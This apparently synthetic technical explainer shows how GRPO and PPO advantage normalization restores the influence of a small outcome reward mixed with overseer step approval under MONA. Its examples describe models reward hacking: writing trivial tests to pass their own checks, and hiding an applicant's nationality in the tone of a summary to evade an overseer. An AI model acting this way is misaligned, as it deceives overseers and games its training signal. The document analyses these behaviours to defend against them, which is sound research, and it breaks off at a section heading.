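# How advantage normalization can restore the influence of a down-weighted outcome reward

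## Step approval, outcome reward and how they become a training signal

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, called an agent, attempts a task, and a person or a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers train language models this way on tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing software. The reward for such a task often has several parts, and the developer multiplies each part by a weight to set how much it counts. Most algorithms rescale the total before they use it. This rescaling, called advantage normalization, can change how much each part counts, which matters for safety when the developer kept one part small on purpose.

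### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

One reason to keep a part of the reward small is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows a bad strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high total reward. An overseer who checks one step at a time can approve every step and still miss the strategy.

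*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes a small programming example. A language model writes ten tests for a coding problem, then writes code that has to pass them. An automatic grader scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each step with the rewards that come after it, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed those tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had held back.

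MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the incentive to set up such a trick by changing what each step earns credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right)$$

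Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the situation at step *i*, π is the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In a companion blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the ordinary way of getting foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and MONA's way "foresight-via-reward". An agent can still learn long plans under MONA, but training reinforces only the parts whose purpose an overseer could see in advance. A theorem in the paper states this change in incentives formally.

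For this to work, the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with a second task, in which a model summarizes a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. They built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries and scored almost perfectly. The MONA model stayed near 70%, the accuracy that an honest summary allows. The researchers then replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulated outcome. A frozen copy of the model finished the episode, and its result served as the approval for the summary. The hidden signalling came back, although the optimization was still myopic.

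MONA has no effect on reward hacks that fit inside a single step. For instance, in the programming task, the model can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The MONA paper defends the method by arguing that a single step is easier to evaluate than a long plan and usually does less damage.

### Adding a small outcome term

The drawback of relying on approval alone, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that a MONA agent will almost by definition earn less observed reward than an ordinary one. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played and expert players first took for a blunder. An overseer will not approve a move that they think is a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present-day systems, where they expect that developers can still detect and patch most reward hacking.

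*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on an earlier version of the same idea, predicts a much greater loss of capability. Suppose an AI that is designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. The proposal may be excellent, but the auditor has not worked through the project and cannot easily tell it from a thousand similar proposals that lead nowhere. The auditor also cannot check whether the AI is really uncertain about the things it proposes to look up. The essay concludes that such an AI might accomplish nothing significant, though its author bases this view on a particular picture of future AI and grants that it may not apply to language models. In the discussion under the companion post, one of MONA's authors expected a milder effect on an agent that operates a computer, which would make some wrong clicks and be somewhat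 inefficient but still be useful.

The size of the performance loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy with ideal approval, meaning approval equal to the value an optimal agent would go on to obtain. The loss therefore comes from the gap between real and ideal approval. When they added noise to the approval in a toy grid world, the agent needed credit from further into the future to perform well, but more such credit also made reward hacking more likely.

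*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same grid world, where the agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. With approval from trained classifiers, the best run reached 11.9%, and Heath observed no cheating. These runs were very short, at 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with roughly a million in the original, and mostly used a single random seed. Undertraining could explain much of the gap and also the absence of cheating.

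A designer who worries about this cost has an obvious compromise: keep the approval as the main reward and add a little of the final result. The mixed reward for step *t* is then

$$r_t = a_t + w \cdot o$$

Step approval, *a<sub>t</sub>*, is the score the overseer gives a single step without seeing how the episode turns out. It covers both MONA's *r<sup>I</sup>* and *r<sup>A</sup>*, which Farquhar and colleagues also did not separate in their language-model experiments. The outcome reward, *o*, scores the final result of the episode, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The nominal weight, *w*, is the coefficient the designer puts on the outcome reward, for example 0.05.

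Every step of the episode receives the same *w·o*. The training algorithm still optimizes each step only for its own *r<sub>t</sub>*, so earlier steps are rewarded for the outcome but never for the approval of later steps. In the programming task, the code-writing step already receives the test result as its immediate reward. The mixed reward would add a small share of that result to the reward for the test-writing step, where the trick begins.

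This mixture is related to MONA, but Farquhar and colleagues did not test it. In their main experiments, the MONA agent and the ordinary agent received identical rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. To vary the trade-off between foresight and safety, they lengthened the optimization horizon. The mixture also departs from their rule that the feedback on a step should not depend on its consequences. They expect more dependence on outcomes to bring higher observed reward and less safety. The designer of a mixed reward accepts some of that dependence and relies on *w* to keep it small, so that a hack that turns a failure into a success adds only 0.05 to the reward of each step that led to it.

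### From reward to policy update

The reward does not act on the agent directly. An algorithm first turns it into an update of the policy, which for a language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A policy-gradient algorithm lets the current policy produce some steps, looks at their rewards, and shifts the network's parameters θ so that the better steps become more probable and the worse ones less:

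$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) \right]$$

*J* is the expected reward, and *y* is a step that the policy produced in situation *s*. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make *y* more probable. The sign of *A* determines whether they move that way or the opposite way, and its size determines how strongly. A step contributes twice as much to the update with *A* = 2 as with *A* = 1.

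Using the raw reward for *A* works poorly. If every reward lies between 10 and 11, every sample raises its own probability, and noise obscures the useful difference between a 10 and an 11. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward in that situation. The result is the advantage, or how much better the sample did than expected. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on which step the policy chose. This is because the probabilities of all possible steps sum to one, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average.

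The two main algorithms here get their baselines in different ways. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, uses a critic, which is a learned value function (usually a second neural network) that predicts future reward from the situation. PPO also clips its updates, so once a step's probability has changed by more than a set fraction from its starting value (30% in Heath's code), that sample can't move it any further.

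Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which has become common for language models, keeps the clipping and drops the critic. As *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes it, a comparison within a group takes the critic's place. The algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes for each response *i*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

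The bar marks the group's mean reward, σ<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) uses this form. Other descriptions, including the one in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), omit ε and divide by σ<sub>r</sub> alone.

Every token (word fragment) of a response carries the same advantage, as *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) explains. *R³L* (2026) applies the formula to whole multi-step episodes, so a single advantage covers everything the agent did. In that form of GRPO, the outcome affects the advantage of every step. With step approval, the natural group is instead a set of alternative steps from the same situation, each with its own approval and the outcome of the episode that followed it.

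The GRPO formula subtracts the mean as a baseline, then divides by the spread. The policy gradient does not require this division, which is meant to put prompts on a common scale so that a prompt whose rewards run from 0 to 100 does not outweigh one whose rewards run from 0 to 1. *Klear-Reasoner* describes the benefit as removing a bias across prompts.

Rescaling of this kind happens in three places in current training code:

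- Within a group. GRPO divides by the spread of the samples for one prompt or one situation. This is group normalization.
- Within a batch. Many PPO implementations subtract the mean of all the advantages in a training batch and divide by their spread. This is batch normalization of advantages, which has nothing to do with the neural-network layer of the same name.
- Through running return statistics. Some code divides each reward, or the targets for the critic, by a running estimate of how much returns (sums of rewards over an episode) have varied during training so far. This is return scaling. Heath switched on a component of this type, VecNormalize, for the approval rewards in the grid world. That reward had no separate outcome term, so there was no weight for the scaling to disturb.

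### What the weight should mean

The nominal weight applies to the reward, but training updates the policy using the advantage. The outcome's influence on training can therefore be measured by its effective weight, which is the difference in final advantage between a success and a failure with equal approval.

With mean-centering only, which means subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread, the effective weight is easy to work out. Take two samples from one group, both with approval *a*, and let one succeed (*o* = 1) and the other fail (*o* = 0). Their advantages differ by

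$$(a + w - \bar{r}) - (a - \bar{r}) = w$$

The approval and the mean cancel, as does any other baseline that the two samples share, such as a critic's prediction for the situation they both started from. So the effective weight equals the nominal weight, whatever the other samples in the group look like.

A third quantity, the outcome share, is the fraction of the mixed reward's variance among the compared samples that comes from the outcome term. If approval and outcome vary independently of each other, it is

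$$\frac{w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(o)}$$

The share depends on the other samples in the group, unlike the effective weight under mean-centering. It is tiny when approval varies a lot within the group, and it is 1 when every sample has the same approval, however small *w* is.

Four samples are enough to see the numbers. Let *w* = 0.05, and let the samples cover every combination of approval 1 or 0 with success or failure:

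| Approval | Outcome | Mixed reward | Advantage, mean-centering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | +0.525 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.475 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.475 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.525 |

The overseer's approval raises the advantage by 1, and success at the task raises it by 0.05. The outcome share is about 0.25%. If all four samples earn approval 1 and only one succeeds, the outcome share rises to 100% because nothing else varies. But the advantages are +0.0375 for the success and −0.0125 for each failure, so they still differ by 0.05 and the update is small.

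A designer who chooses *w* = 0.05 intends the outcome to count one twentieth as much as approval, both in groups where the overseer has strong preferences and in groups where the overseer has none.

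## Theory: dividing by a group's spread cancels the outcome weight

GRPO's group normalization works against that intention, because the spread it divides by is smallest when the overseer has no preference between the samples. In a flat-approval group, where all samples have equal or nearly equal step approval, the spread comes almost entirely from the outcome term *w·o*. The weight *w* then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

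### The advantage of a mixed reward

Suppose the algorithm draws *G* samples from the same situation, and sample *i* earns approval *a<sub>i</sub>* and outcome *o<sub>i</sub>*. Subtracting the group mean from the mixed reward leaves

$$r_i - \bar{r} = (a_i - \bar{a}) + w\,(o_i - \bar{o})$$

The spread follows from the rule for the variance of a sum:

$$\sigma_r^2 = \sigma_a^2 + w^2\sigma_o^2 + 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,o)$$

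Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use the same identity for any number of reward terms, where the variance of the total is the sum of all the pairwise covariances. Putting the two lines together gives the group-normalized advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{(a_i - \bar{a}) + w\,(o_i - \bar{o})}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + w^2\sigma_o^2 + 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,o)} + \epsilon}$$

After normalization, the advantages of a success and a failure with equal approval differ by *w*/(σ<sub>r</sub> + ε), which is the effective weight of the outcome. One unit of approval changes the advantage by 1/(σ<sub>r</sub> + ε).

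The covariance is positive when the overseer tends to approve the steps that lead to success. It then widens the spread and shrinks all the advantages in the group a little. It can never exceed σ<sub>a</sub>σ<sub>o</sub> in size, so it disappears along with the approval spread. As σ<sub>a</sub> goes to zero, what remains is

$$A_i \to \frac{w\,(o_i - \bar{o})}{w\,\sigma_o + \epsilon} = \frac{o_i - \bar{o}}{\sigma_o + \epsilon/w}$$

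The weight survives only next to ε, and ε is usually tiny.

Apart from the effect of ε, multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the result of group normalization. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) relies on this property for a correctness reward plus a formatting reward that is constant within the group. Flat approval is also constant within the group, and *w* is a positive multiplier, so neither changes the result.

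Between flat and varied approval the change is gradual. If approval and outcome are uncorrelated, and ε is negligible, the effective weight is

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + w^2\sigma_o^2}}$$

The crossover lies at *w*σ<sub>o</sub> = σ<sub>a</sub>, where approval and outcome each contribute half of the variance. The effective weight there is already 71% of its maximum of 1/σ<sub>o</sub>.

### Eight samples, two successes

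In this example, two of a group's eight samples succeed and *w* = 0.05. For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the spread of a group with *k* successes among *G* samples as √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is 0.433 here.

If all eight samples have the same approval, each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The effective weight is 2.31. A nominal weight of 0.5 or 0.01 would produce almost the same numbers. With mean-centering only, the advantages would be +0.0375 and −0.0125, as in the earlier group of four, so the division has enlarged them 46-fold. (Code that computes the standard deviation with *G* − 1 in place of *G* gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

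Now suppose the overseer gives four samples an approval of 1.0 and the other four 0.6, with one success in each half. Approval and outcome are then uncorrelated, and the approval spread is 0.2. The mixed reward has a spread of 0.201, nearly all of it from approval. Success contributes only 0.0375/0.201 = 0.19 to a sample's advantage, and the effective weight falls to 0.25.

The same calculation for other approval spreads shows how quickly the outcome takes over:

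| Approval spread in the group | Outcome share | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 54% | 1.70 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.31 |

The crossover in this example is at an approval spread of 0.022. If an overseer scores steps from 0 to 100, scores that typically differ from their mean by about two points would be enough to reach it, even without exact ties.

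### The distortion lies between groups

Dividing by a group's spread does not change the trade-off between approval and outcome within that group. Every sample has the same denominator, so a success is still worth exactly *w* units of approval. Hu and colleagues make this point about summed rewards in general.

The weight *w* still determines which samples training reinforces, but not how strongly. Suppose that, in a slightly different group, the overseer gives the six failures 1.00 and the two successes 0.96. The mixed rewards are then 1.00 and 1.01, so the successes receive the full +1.73. If the overseer had given the successes 0.94, their mixed reward would be 0.99 and they would receive −1.73, because the overseer would have marked them down by more than the 0.05 that a success adds.

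The problem arises because each update averages over many groups, and all situations share one set of network parameters. In the flat group above, a success raises the advantage by 2.31. In the group with an approval spread of 0.2, one unit of approval raises it by 1/0.201 = 4.97. A success in the first group therefore counts as much as 0.46 units of approval in the second, although the designer asked for 0.05.

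In the test-writing task that Farquhar and colleagues used, suppose the overseer recognizes trivial tests on some problems and scores them 0.6, against 1.0 for good ones. On other problems the overseer can't tell the difference and scores everything 1.0, while trivial tests turn failures into successes. With mean-centering only, the advantage gap is 0.4 against trivial tests on the first kind of problem and 0.05 in their favour on the second. After group normalization with the spreads from the worked example, the gaps are 1.99 against and 2.31 in favour. Normalization therefore raises the incentive to write trivial tests from one eighth of the deterrent to slightly more than the deterrent.

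A factor that enlarged all groups equally could be offset by changing the learning rate. Bay and Yearick use this argument to show that the division is the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes the training objective. Subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each sample with the average of the others, which is an unbiased baseline. With binary rewards and large groups, the objective is the success probability *p* under mean-centering alone, and 2 arcsin √*p* when the division is added. In a flat-approval group, the factor *w* scales the first objective but is absent from the second.

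They also show that the update for a single group with binary rewards is the difference between the average gradient direction of the successes and that of the failures, multiplied by the group's spread. For the flat group of eight, the multiplier is 0.433, the same as in a run that rewards only the outcome. With mean-centering only, the multiplier would be *w*σ<sub>o</sub>², or 0.0094.

Gwak and Ritter (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* that the change in the parameters depends not only on the advantages but also on the policy's gradients, on clipping and on any penalty for drifting from a reference model. A 46-fold larger advantage therefore need not produce a 46-fold larger change in the parameters.

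In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far the exchange rate between groups can vary in a related case. They train a model to recommend films and books from Reddit threads, and one reward they consider is the fraction of a thread's responders who named a title. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, the scale that group normalization applies stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. With fractional rewards and *n* responders, the division can multiply the weight of a single responder's vote by *n*. If one of 40 people named a title, and only one recommendation list in the group contains it, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the title.

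A mixed reward with *w* = 0.05 has the same problem, with a worst case of 1/*w*, or twenty-fold. If eight samples are equally approved and only one succeeds, it receives exactly the same advantage as a lone approved step among eight samples with equal outcomes. Li and colleagues treat their bound as a worst case, not a typical result, because the fractional reward trained normally on one model once they controlled for list length.

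### How small a weight has to be before ε matters

The formula depends on *w* only through ε/*w*, so a designer might hope to restore the weight's effect by making *w* smaller. Gwak and Ritter derive an exact expression of the same form for their own small reward term, with ε/*w* added to the spread. The weight begins to matter when ε/*w* is about as large as σ<sub>o</sub>.

The value of ε depends on the code. The GRPO example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, and so do Li and colleagues. Gwak and Ritter add 0.000001. With ε = 0.0001 and the flat group of eight, the results are:

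- At *w* = 0.05, ε lowers the advantages by about 0.5%.
- At *w* = 0.001, it lowers them by 19%.
- At *w* = 0.0002, it roughly halves them.

To get an effective weight of 0.05 in this group, the designer would have to set *w* to about 0.000005. That weight would give the outcome almost no influence in a group where approval varies. With ε = 0.000001, all these thresholds are a hundred times lower.

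A much larger constant does restore the weight. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a model trained to operate mobile phones, with a reward of 1 for success minus a small penalty for inefficient execution. The paper takes the same limit as above, with success in place of approval, and shows that the penalty's coefficient cancels once every attempt in a group succeeds. In groups with a high success rate, the trainer therefore never divides by less than a fixed floor. The floor equals the spread of a binary reward at a chosen success rate, so it is thousands of times larger than a typical ε. A floor of 0.433 would reduce the effective weight in the flat group of eight to 0.05/0.433 = 0.12, and halving *w* would then halve that weight.

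### Two published proofs of the same cancellation

Two papers from 2026 state the cancellation as a formal proposition. In both, the large term is task success and the small term is an extra signal, whereas in approval-plus-outcome training the outcome is the small term. The algebra is the same in either case, because it only requires that the large term is the same across the group and the small term varies.

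Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studies language-model agents that earn a large reward for finishing a long task and a small one for predicting what they will observe next. In a group where every attempt fails, the total reward of attempt *i* is

$$R_i = C + \lambda s_i - p_i$$

*C* is the task reward that all the attempts share, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the accumulated prediction score, λ is its coefficient, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is a penalty for invalid actions. The proposition requires the prediction term to dominate the spread, so λσ<sub>s</sub> must be much larger than both σ<sub>p</sub> and ε. The advantage then tends to (*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s̄*)/σ<sub>s</sub>, which does not contain λ. Wang's training runs, which varied λ tenfold, support this.

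The condition also matters for approval-plus-outcome training, because real rewards often include other small terms, such as a penalty for length or bad formatting. When approval is the same across a group, the advantage depends on how much the outcome varies relative to those terms. Wang shows that if the penalties vary much more than the prediction term, they dominate the advantage, and λ again has no influence on its limit. The coefficient matters only while the two spreads are of similar size.

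The second proof concerns a model that answers questions about images and can crop them for a closer look. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, pay 1 for a correct answer and charge a price ρ = 0.05 for every crop that does not pass a test of whether the model needed it and used it. Consider a group in which all answers are correct and no crop passes the test, and let *n<sub>j</sub>* be the number of crops in attempt *j*. Ordinary GRPO gives

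$$A_j = -\frac{n_j - \bar{n}}{\mathrm{std}(n)}$$

Dividing by the group's spread cancels the per-crop penalty ρ. If the algorithm only centers the penalty term, as the paper's method does, the advantage is −ρ(*n<sub>j</sub>* − *n̄*), and an attempt with one more crop than another has an advantage exactly 0.05 lower. In a group of eight where a single attempt makes one extra crop, that attempt's advantage is −2.47 under ordinary GRPO and −0.044 under centering.

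Peng and colleagues set the penalty for cropping so low that every correct attempt earns at least 0.7 more than every wrong one, however many crops it makes. Gwak and Ritter capped their extra term at 0.05 so that it could never reverse the order of right and wrong answers, and they note that this cap does not limit the normalized advantage. In the approval case, a designer can likewise prove that the outcome will never override a clear preference of the overseer, but this does not limit the outcome's influence in groups where the overseer has no preference.

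A slight discount for longer answers causes the same problem. It creates tiny reward differences among correct answers, and dividing by the group's spread turns them into advantages as large as those in a group with real failures. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) calls this the "Normalization-Amplification Problem" and keeps only the mean-centering to avoid it.

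These cases differ from the approval case in how often the cancellation is complete. The outcome is binary, so all-fail and all-correct groups are exact ties. In a group of eight, its spread is either zero or at least 0.33, so a single success among failures is enough for the outcome to affect the advantages. Approval is often a graded score, as are most of the extra signals in these papers, and near-ties in approval leave the outcome with part of its maximum effect, as in the table above.

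### Which samples share a spread

The analysis so far assumes that the algorithm compares alternative steps from the same situation. Training code for multi-step agents forms comparison pools in several ways, and the choice determines where flat approval occurs and what effect it has.

The closest match to the assumption is GiGPO, which *T²PO* (2026) builds on. GiGPO looks across all attempts at a task and compares the actions that the agent took from the same environment state. These groups can be very small. If a group has only two samples, with equal approval and different outcomes, their advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the outcome weight is (or ±0.71 if the standard deviation uses *G* − 1). However, GiGPO compares discounted returns, so a step also gets credit for later rewards. To keep MONA's short horizon, a trainer would have to compare only the mixed reward of the step itself.

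*A²TGPO* (2026) compares steps that share a prompt and a position, so all the third steps taken on one prompt form a pool. Attempts that have already ended drop out of later pools. Under such a scheme, equal approval across a pool is most likely at routine steps. If every attempt begins by opening the same file, the overseer approves all the first steps equally, and the final outcome then determines which way of opening the file training reinforces.

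Other methods put all the steps of all the attempts at a prompt into one pool. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, does this in its variant for process supervision, where a reward model scores each reasoning step. A shared pool weakens the distortion within a prompt, because steps where approval is flat and steps where it varies are divided by the same spread. Suppose eight attempts have ten steps each, approval is flat at 1.0 on nine of the steps, and on the tenth it is 1.0 for half the attempts and 0.6 for the other half. If each position had its own pool, the effective outcome weight would be 2.31 on the nine flat steps and 0.25 on the tenth. In the shared pool it is 0.56 on all ten, and a success counts as much as 0.05 units of approval at every step of that prompt. The effective weight can still differ between prompts, and it is the full 2.31 on a prompt where the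 overseer approves everything.

The two approaches have opposite drawbacks. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) defends the shared pool because it does not force every position to the same variance, so larger rewards stay larger. *A²TGPO* objects that pooling distorts how a step ranks against its real alternatives. In the ten-step example, the shared mean is 0.98 excluding the outcome, so every approved step gets a small positive push, including the routine ones that had no alternative.

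*DeepSeekMath*'s process variant would also change the weight in a second way, because after normalizing, it sets each step's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from that step to the end. If every step's reward contains *w·o*, the advantage of the first step in a ten-step attempt includes the outcome ten times. It also includes the approval of all the later steps, which the mixed reward was supposed to rule out.

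A trainer can also compare whole attempts, as *DeepSeekMath*'s main version and R³L do. The outcome's influence then depends on how many times *w·o* is added to the total. If each of 50 steps contributes its approval plus *w·o*, the total contains the outcome 50 times. Approval differences that are independent from step to step partly cancel in the sum, so their spread grows only about sevenfold, the square root of 50. The outcome would supply more than half of the variance whenever the approval spread per step is below 0.15, compared with 0.022 when single steps are compared. If *w·o* is added only once per attempt, this threshold falls to 0.003.

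The size of the pool limits how large an advantage can get. If the standard deviation is computed with *n* − 1, no normalized score among *n* values can exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*. The limit is 1.5 for four samples and about 14 for 200. Wang used this bound to identify the pool in the training code, where advantages reached 5 to 9. Those values are too large for a pool of four attempts but possible for one of 200 steps.

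When all the samples in a group have the same score except one, that one's advantage reaches the limit exactly. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct answers in which one has a slightly lower score on an extra criterion. That answer gets an advantage of −2.47, no matter how small the difference is.

For the outcome reward, the larger limit matters only if the reward is assigned to a single step. Consider a group of four 50-step attempts, with one success and the same approval at every step. If every step carries its attempt's outcome, 50 of the 200 samples are successes, and each gets a normalized advantage of about 1.73. If only the final step carries the outcome, as in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, the successful attempt's final step gets about 14.

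### Approval saturates as training goes on

Flat-approval groups can arise from ignorance, as with the auditor of the airplane project. They also become more common when training works, because approval varies less between samples as the agent gets better at producing steps the overseer approves of.

Bay and Yearick give the probability that all *G* samples in a group receive the same binary score as *q<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *q*)*<sup>G</sup>*, where *q* is the chance of a positive score. With yes-or-no approval and groups of eight, less than 1% of groups have identical scores when the overseer approves half of all steps. That share rises to 43% at an approval rate of 90% and 92% at 99%.

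An outcome signal also requires that the outcomes in the group differ. If a quarter of attempts succeed, 90% of groups contain both a success and a failure. If approval and outcome are independent, the outcome alone determines the advantages in about 39% of all groups when the approval rate is 90%, and in 83% when it is 99%. With mean-centering only, the advantages in these groups would be of size 0.05. Group normalization makes them as large as the advantages that approval produced early in training. The run therefore shifts from training mostly on approval to training mostly on outcomes, even though *w* has not changed.

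The pressure lasts as long as outcomes keep varying. Under Wang's second proposition, the small term's contribution to the advantage goes to zero when the term stops varying within the group. An agent that almost always succeeds or almost always fails gives the algorithm few differences in outcome to enlarge. The outcome has the most influence on a task that the agent solves some of the time, using steps that the overseer nearly always approves.

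## Theory: critics, batch statistics and return scaling in PPO

PPO uses a critic's prediction as its baseline instead of comparing a step with other steps from the same situation. Implementations that normalize advantages usually divide them by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A small outcome term can still end up at full size, because subtracting the critic's prediction removes the predictable part of the approval reward, and the division then enlarges what is left.

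### The critic absorbs predictable approval

Training reduces the squared gap between the critic's prediction and the return that actually followed, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). With the mixed reward and MONA's short horizon, the return of a step is simply its own reward, *a<sub>t</sub>* + *w·o*. A well-trained critic therefore predicts the average approval in that situation, *â*, plus *w* times the probability of success, *p̂*. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction:

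$$A_t = \left(a_t - \hat{a}(s_t)\right) + w\left(o - \hat{p}(s_t)\right)$$

The first bracket is zero if the overseer gives the same score to every step that the policy takes from situation *s<sub>t</sub>*. The score may differ between situations, for example 0.9 in easy ones and 0.5 in hard ones, because the critic can learn those differences. But a critic whose only input is the situation predicts the same value for every step taken from it, so it cannot remove the overseer's preference for one step over another. The condition is the same as in a flat-approval group, although PPO needs only one sample per situation.

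The second bracket is rarely zero, because an outcome is either 0 or 1 and the prediction lies in between unless success or failure is certain. Even a perfect critic therefore leaves a standard deviation of *w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Critics for language models can absorb more than this. In the setup of Zheng and colleagues, each token is an action, and the state includes all the text so far. Halfway through a step, the critic may therefore already predict a low score for it, which leaves less of the approval difference for the remaining tokens. The outcome is usually harder to predict from a partial step because it also depends on steps that the agent has not yet taken.

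Suppose that the critic predicts approval perfectly, that its predicted chance of success is 0.25 at every step, and that *w* = 0.05. The advantage is 0.05 × 0.75 = +0.0375 in a successful episode and −0.0125 in a failed one. If a quarter of the steps in the batch come from successful episodes, the mean advantage is zero and the spread is 0.0217. After batch normalization, the advantage is

$$\frac{w\,(o - 0.25)}{w\sqrt{0.25 \cdot 0.75}} = \frac{o - 0.25}{0.433}$$

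The result is +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. The effective weight is 2.31, as in the flat group of eight, and *w* has cancelled.

Ordinary PPO, which also credits a step with later rewards, produces the same numbers if the designer gives the reward *w·o* once, at the end of the episode. Without discounting or bootstrapping (using the critic's estimates in place of later rewards), the advantage is the sum of the remaining rewards minus the critic's prediction, and future approval cancels because it appears in both.

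Most PPO code does bootstrap to some extent. It uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as PPO's usual way of computing advantages. GAE adds up the step-to-step changes in the critic's forecast, giving less weight to changes further in the future. If the forecast stays at 0.25 until the end, the only change comes at the last step. With a GAE parameter of 0.95, as in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020), the weight on that change shrinks by 5% for each step further back. In ten-step episodes, the effective weight after normalization is 2.85 on the last step and 1.79 on the first, whatever *w* is.

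### Critic error and contested prompts

Errors in a real critic reduce the enlargement. If the critic's approval predictions are off by 0.05 (the standard deviation of the error across situations), the batch spread rises from 0.0217 to 0.054 and the effective weight falls to 0.92. If they are off by 0.2, the weight falls to 0.25. An error that is the same in every situation has no effect, because subtracting the batch mean removes it.

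The GRPO formula applies here, with unpredicted approval replacing the group's approval spread. In GRPO, that spread reflects the overseer's preferences, which training should follow. But a critic that sees only the situation makes the same error for every step taken there, so its error reduces the outcome reward's influence without indicating which step the overseer prefers.

This dilution can fade as the critic improves. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul et al., 2021) describes a related danger called noise amplification. Dividing prediction errors by their own recent size enlarges whatever error remains as predictions improve. In a small regression problem where the correct output was always zero, the rescaled version learned faster at first, but then its error jumped about a thousandfold, and this pattern kept repeating. The paper is about training value functions, not policies, but dividing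 advantages by their spread has the same effect. With a mixed reward, the enlarged remainder includes the outcome reward, which the policy can learn to pursue.

Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) point out in *Muesli* that normalized advantages do not become small even when the policy is close to optimal, so their agent relies on a falling learning rate to converge. How much dividing by their spread enlarges the advantages over a run depends on the task. On simulated robot tasks, Hsu and colleagues found that the spread of the raw advantages either fell quickly and levelled off or rose gradually.

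A few situations in which the overseer has a preference can shrink the outcome's influence across the whole batch, because the variance depends on squared differences. Suppose that 1% of situations are contested, meaning that the overseer scores half of the policy's steps 1 and the other half 0, while approval is flat everywhere else. The batch spread is then 0.054, and the outcome's effective weight is 0.92 on every step. If 5% of situations are contested, the effective weight is 0.44. The outcome supplies at least half of the variance only if no more than about one situation in 530 is contested.

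The protection is weaker if the code computes its statistics on a minibatch, the part of the batch used for a single parameter update. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this per-minibatch version as a common detail of PPO code. Hsu and colleagues use minibatches of 64 steps. If 1% of situations are contested, 53% of minibatches of that size would contain no contested step, and the outcome would get its full effective weight of about 2.31 in those minibatches.

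### One divisor for the whole batch

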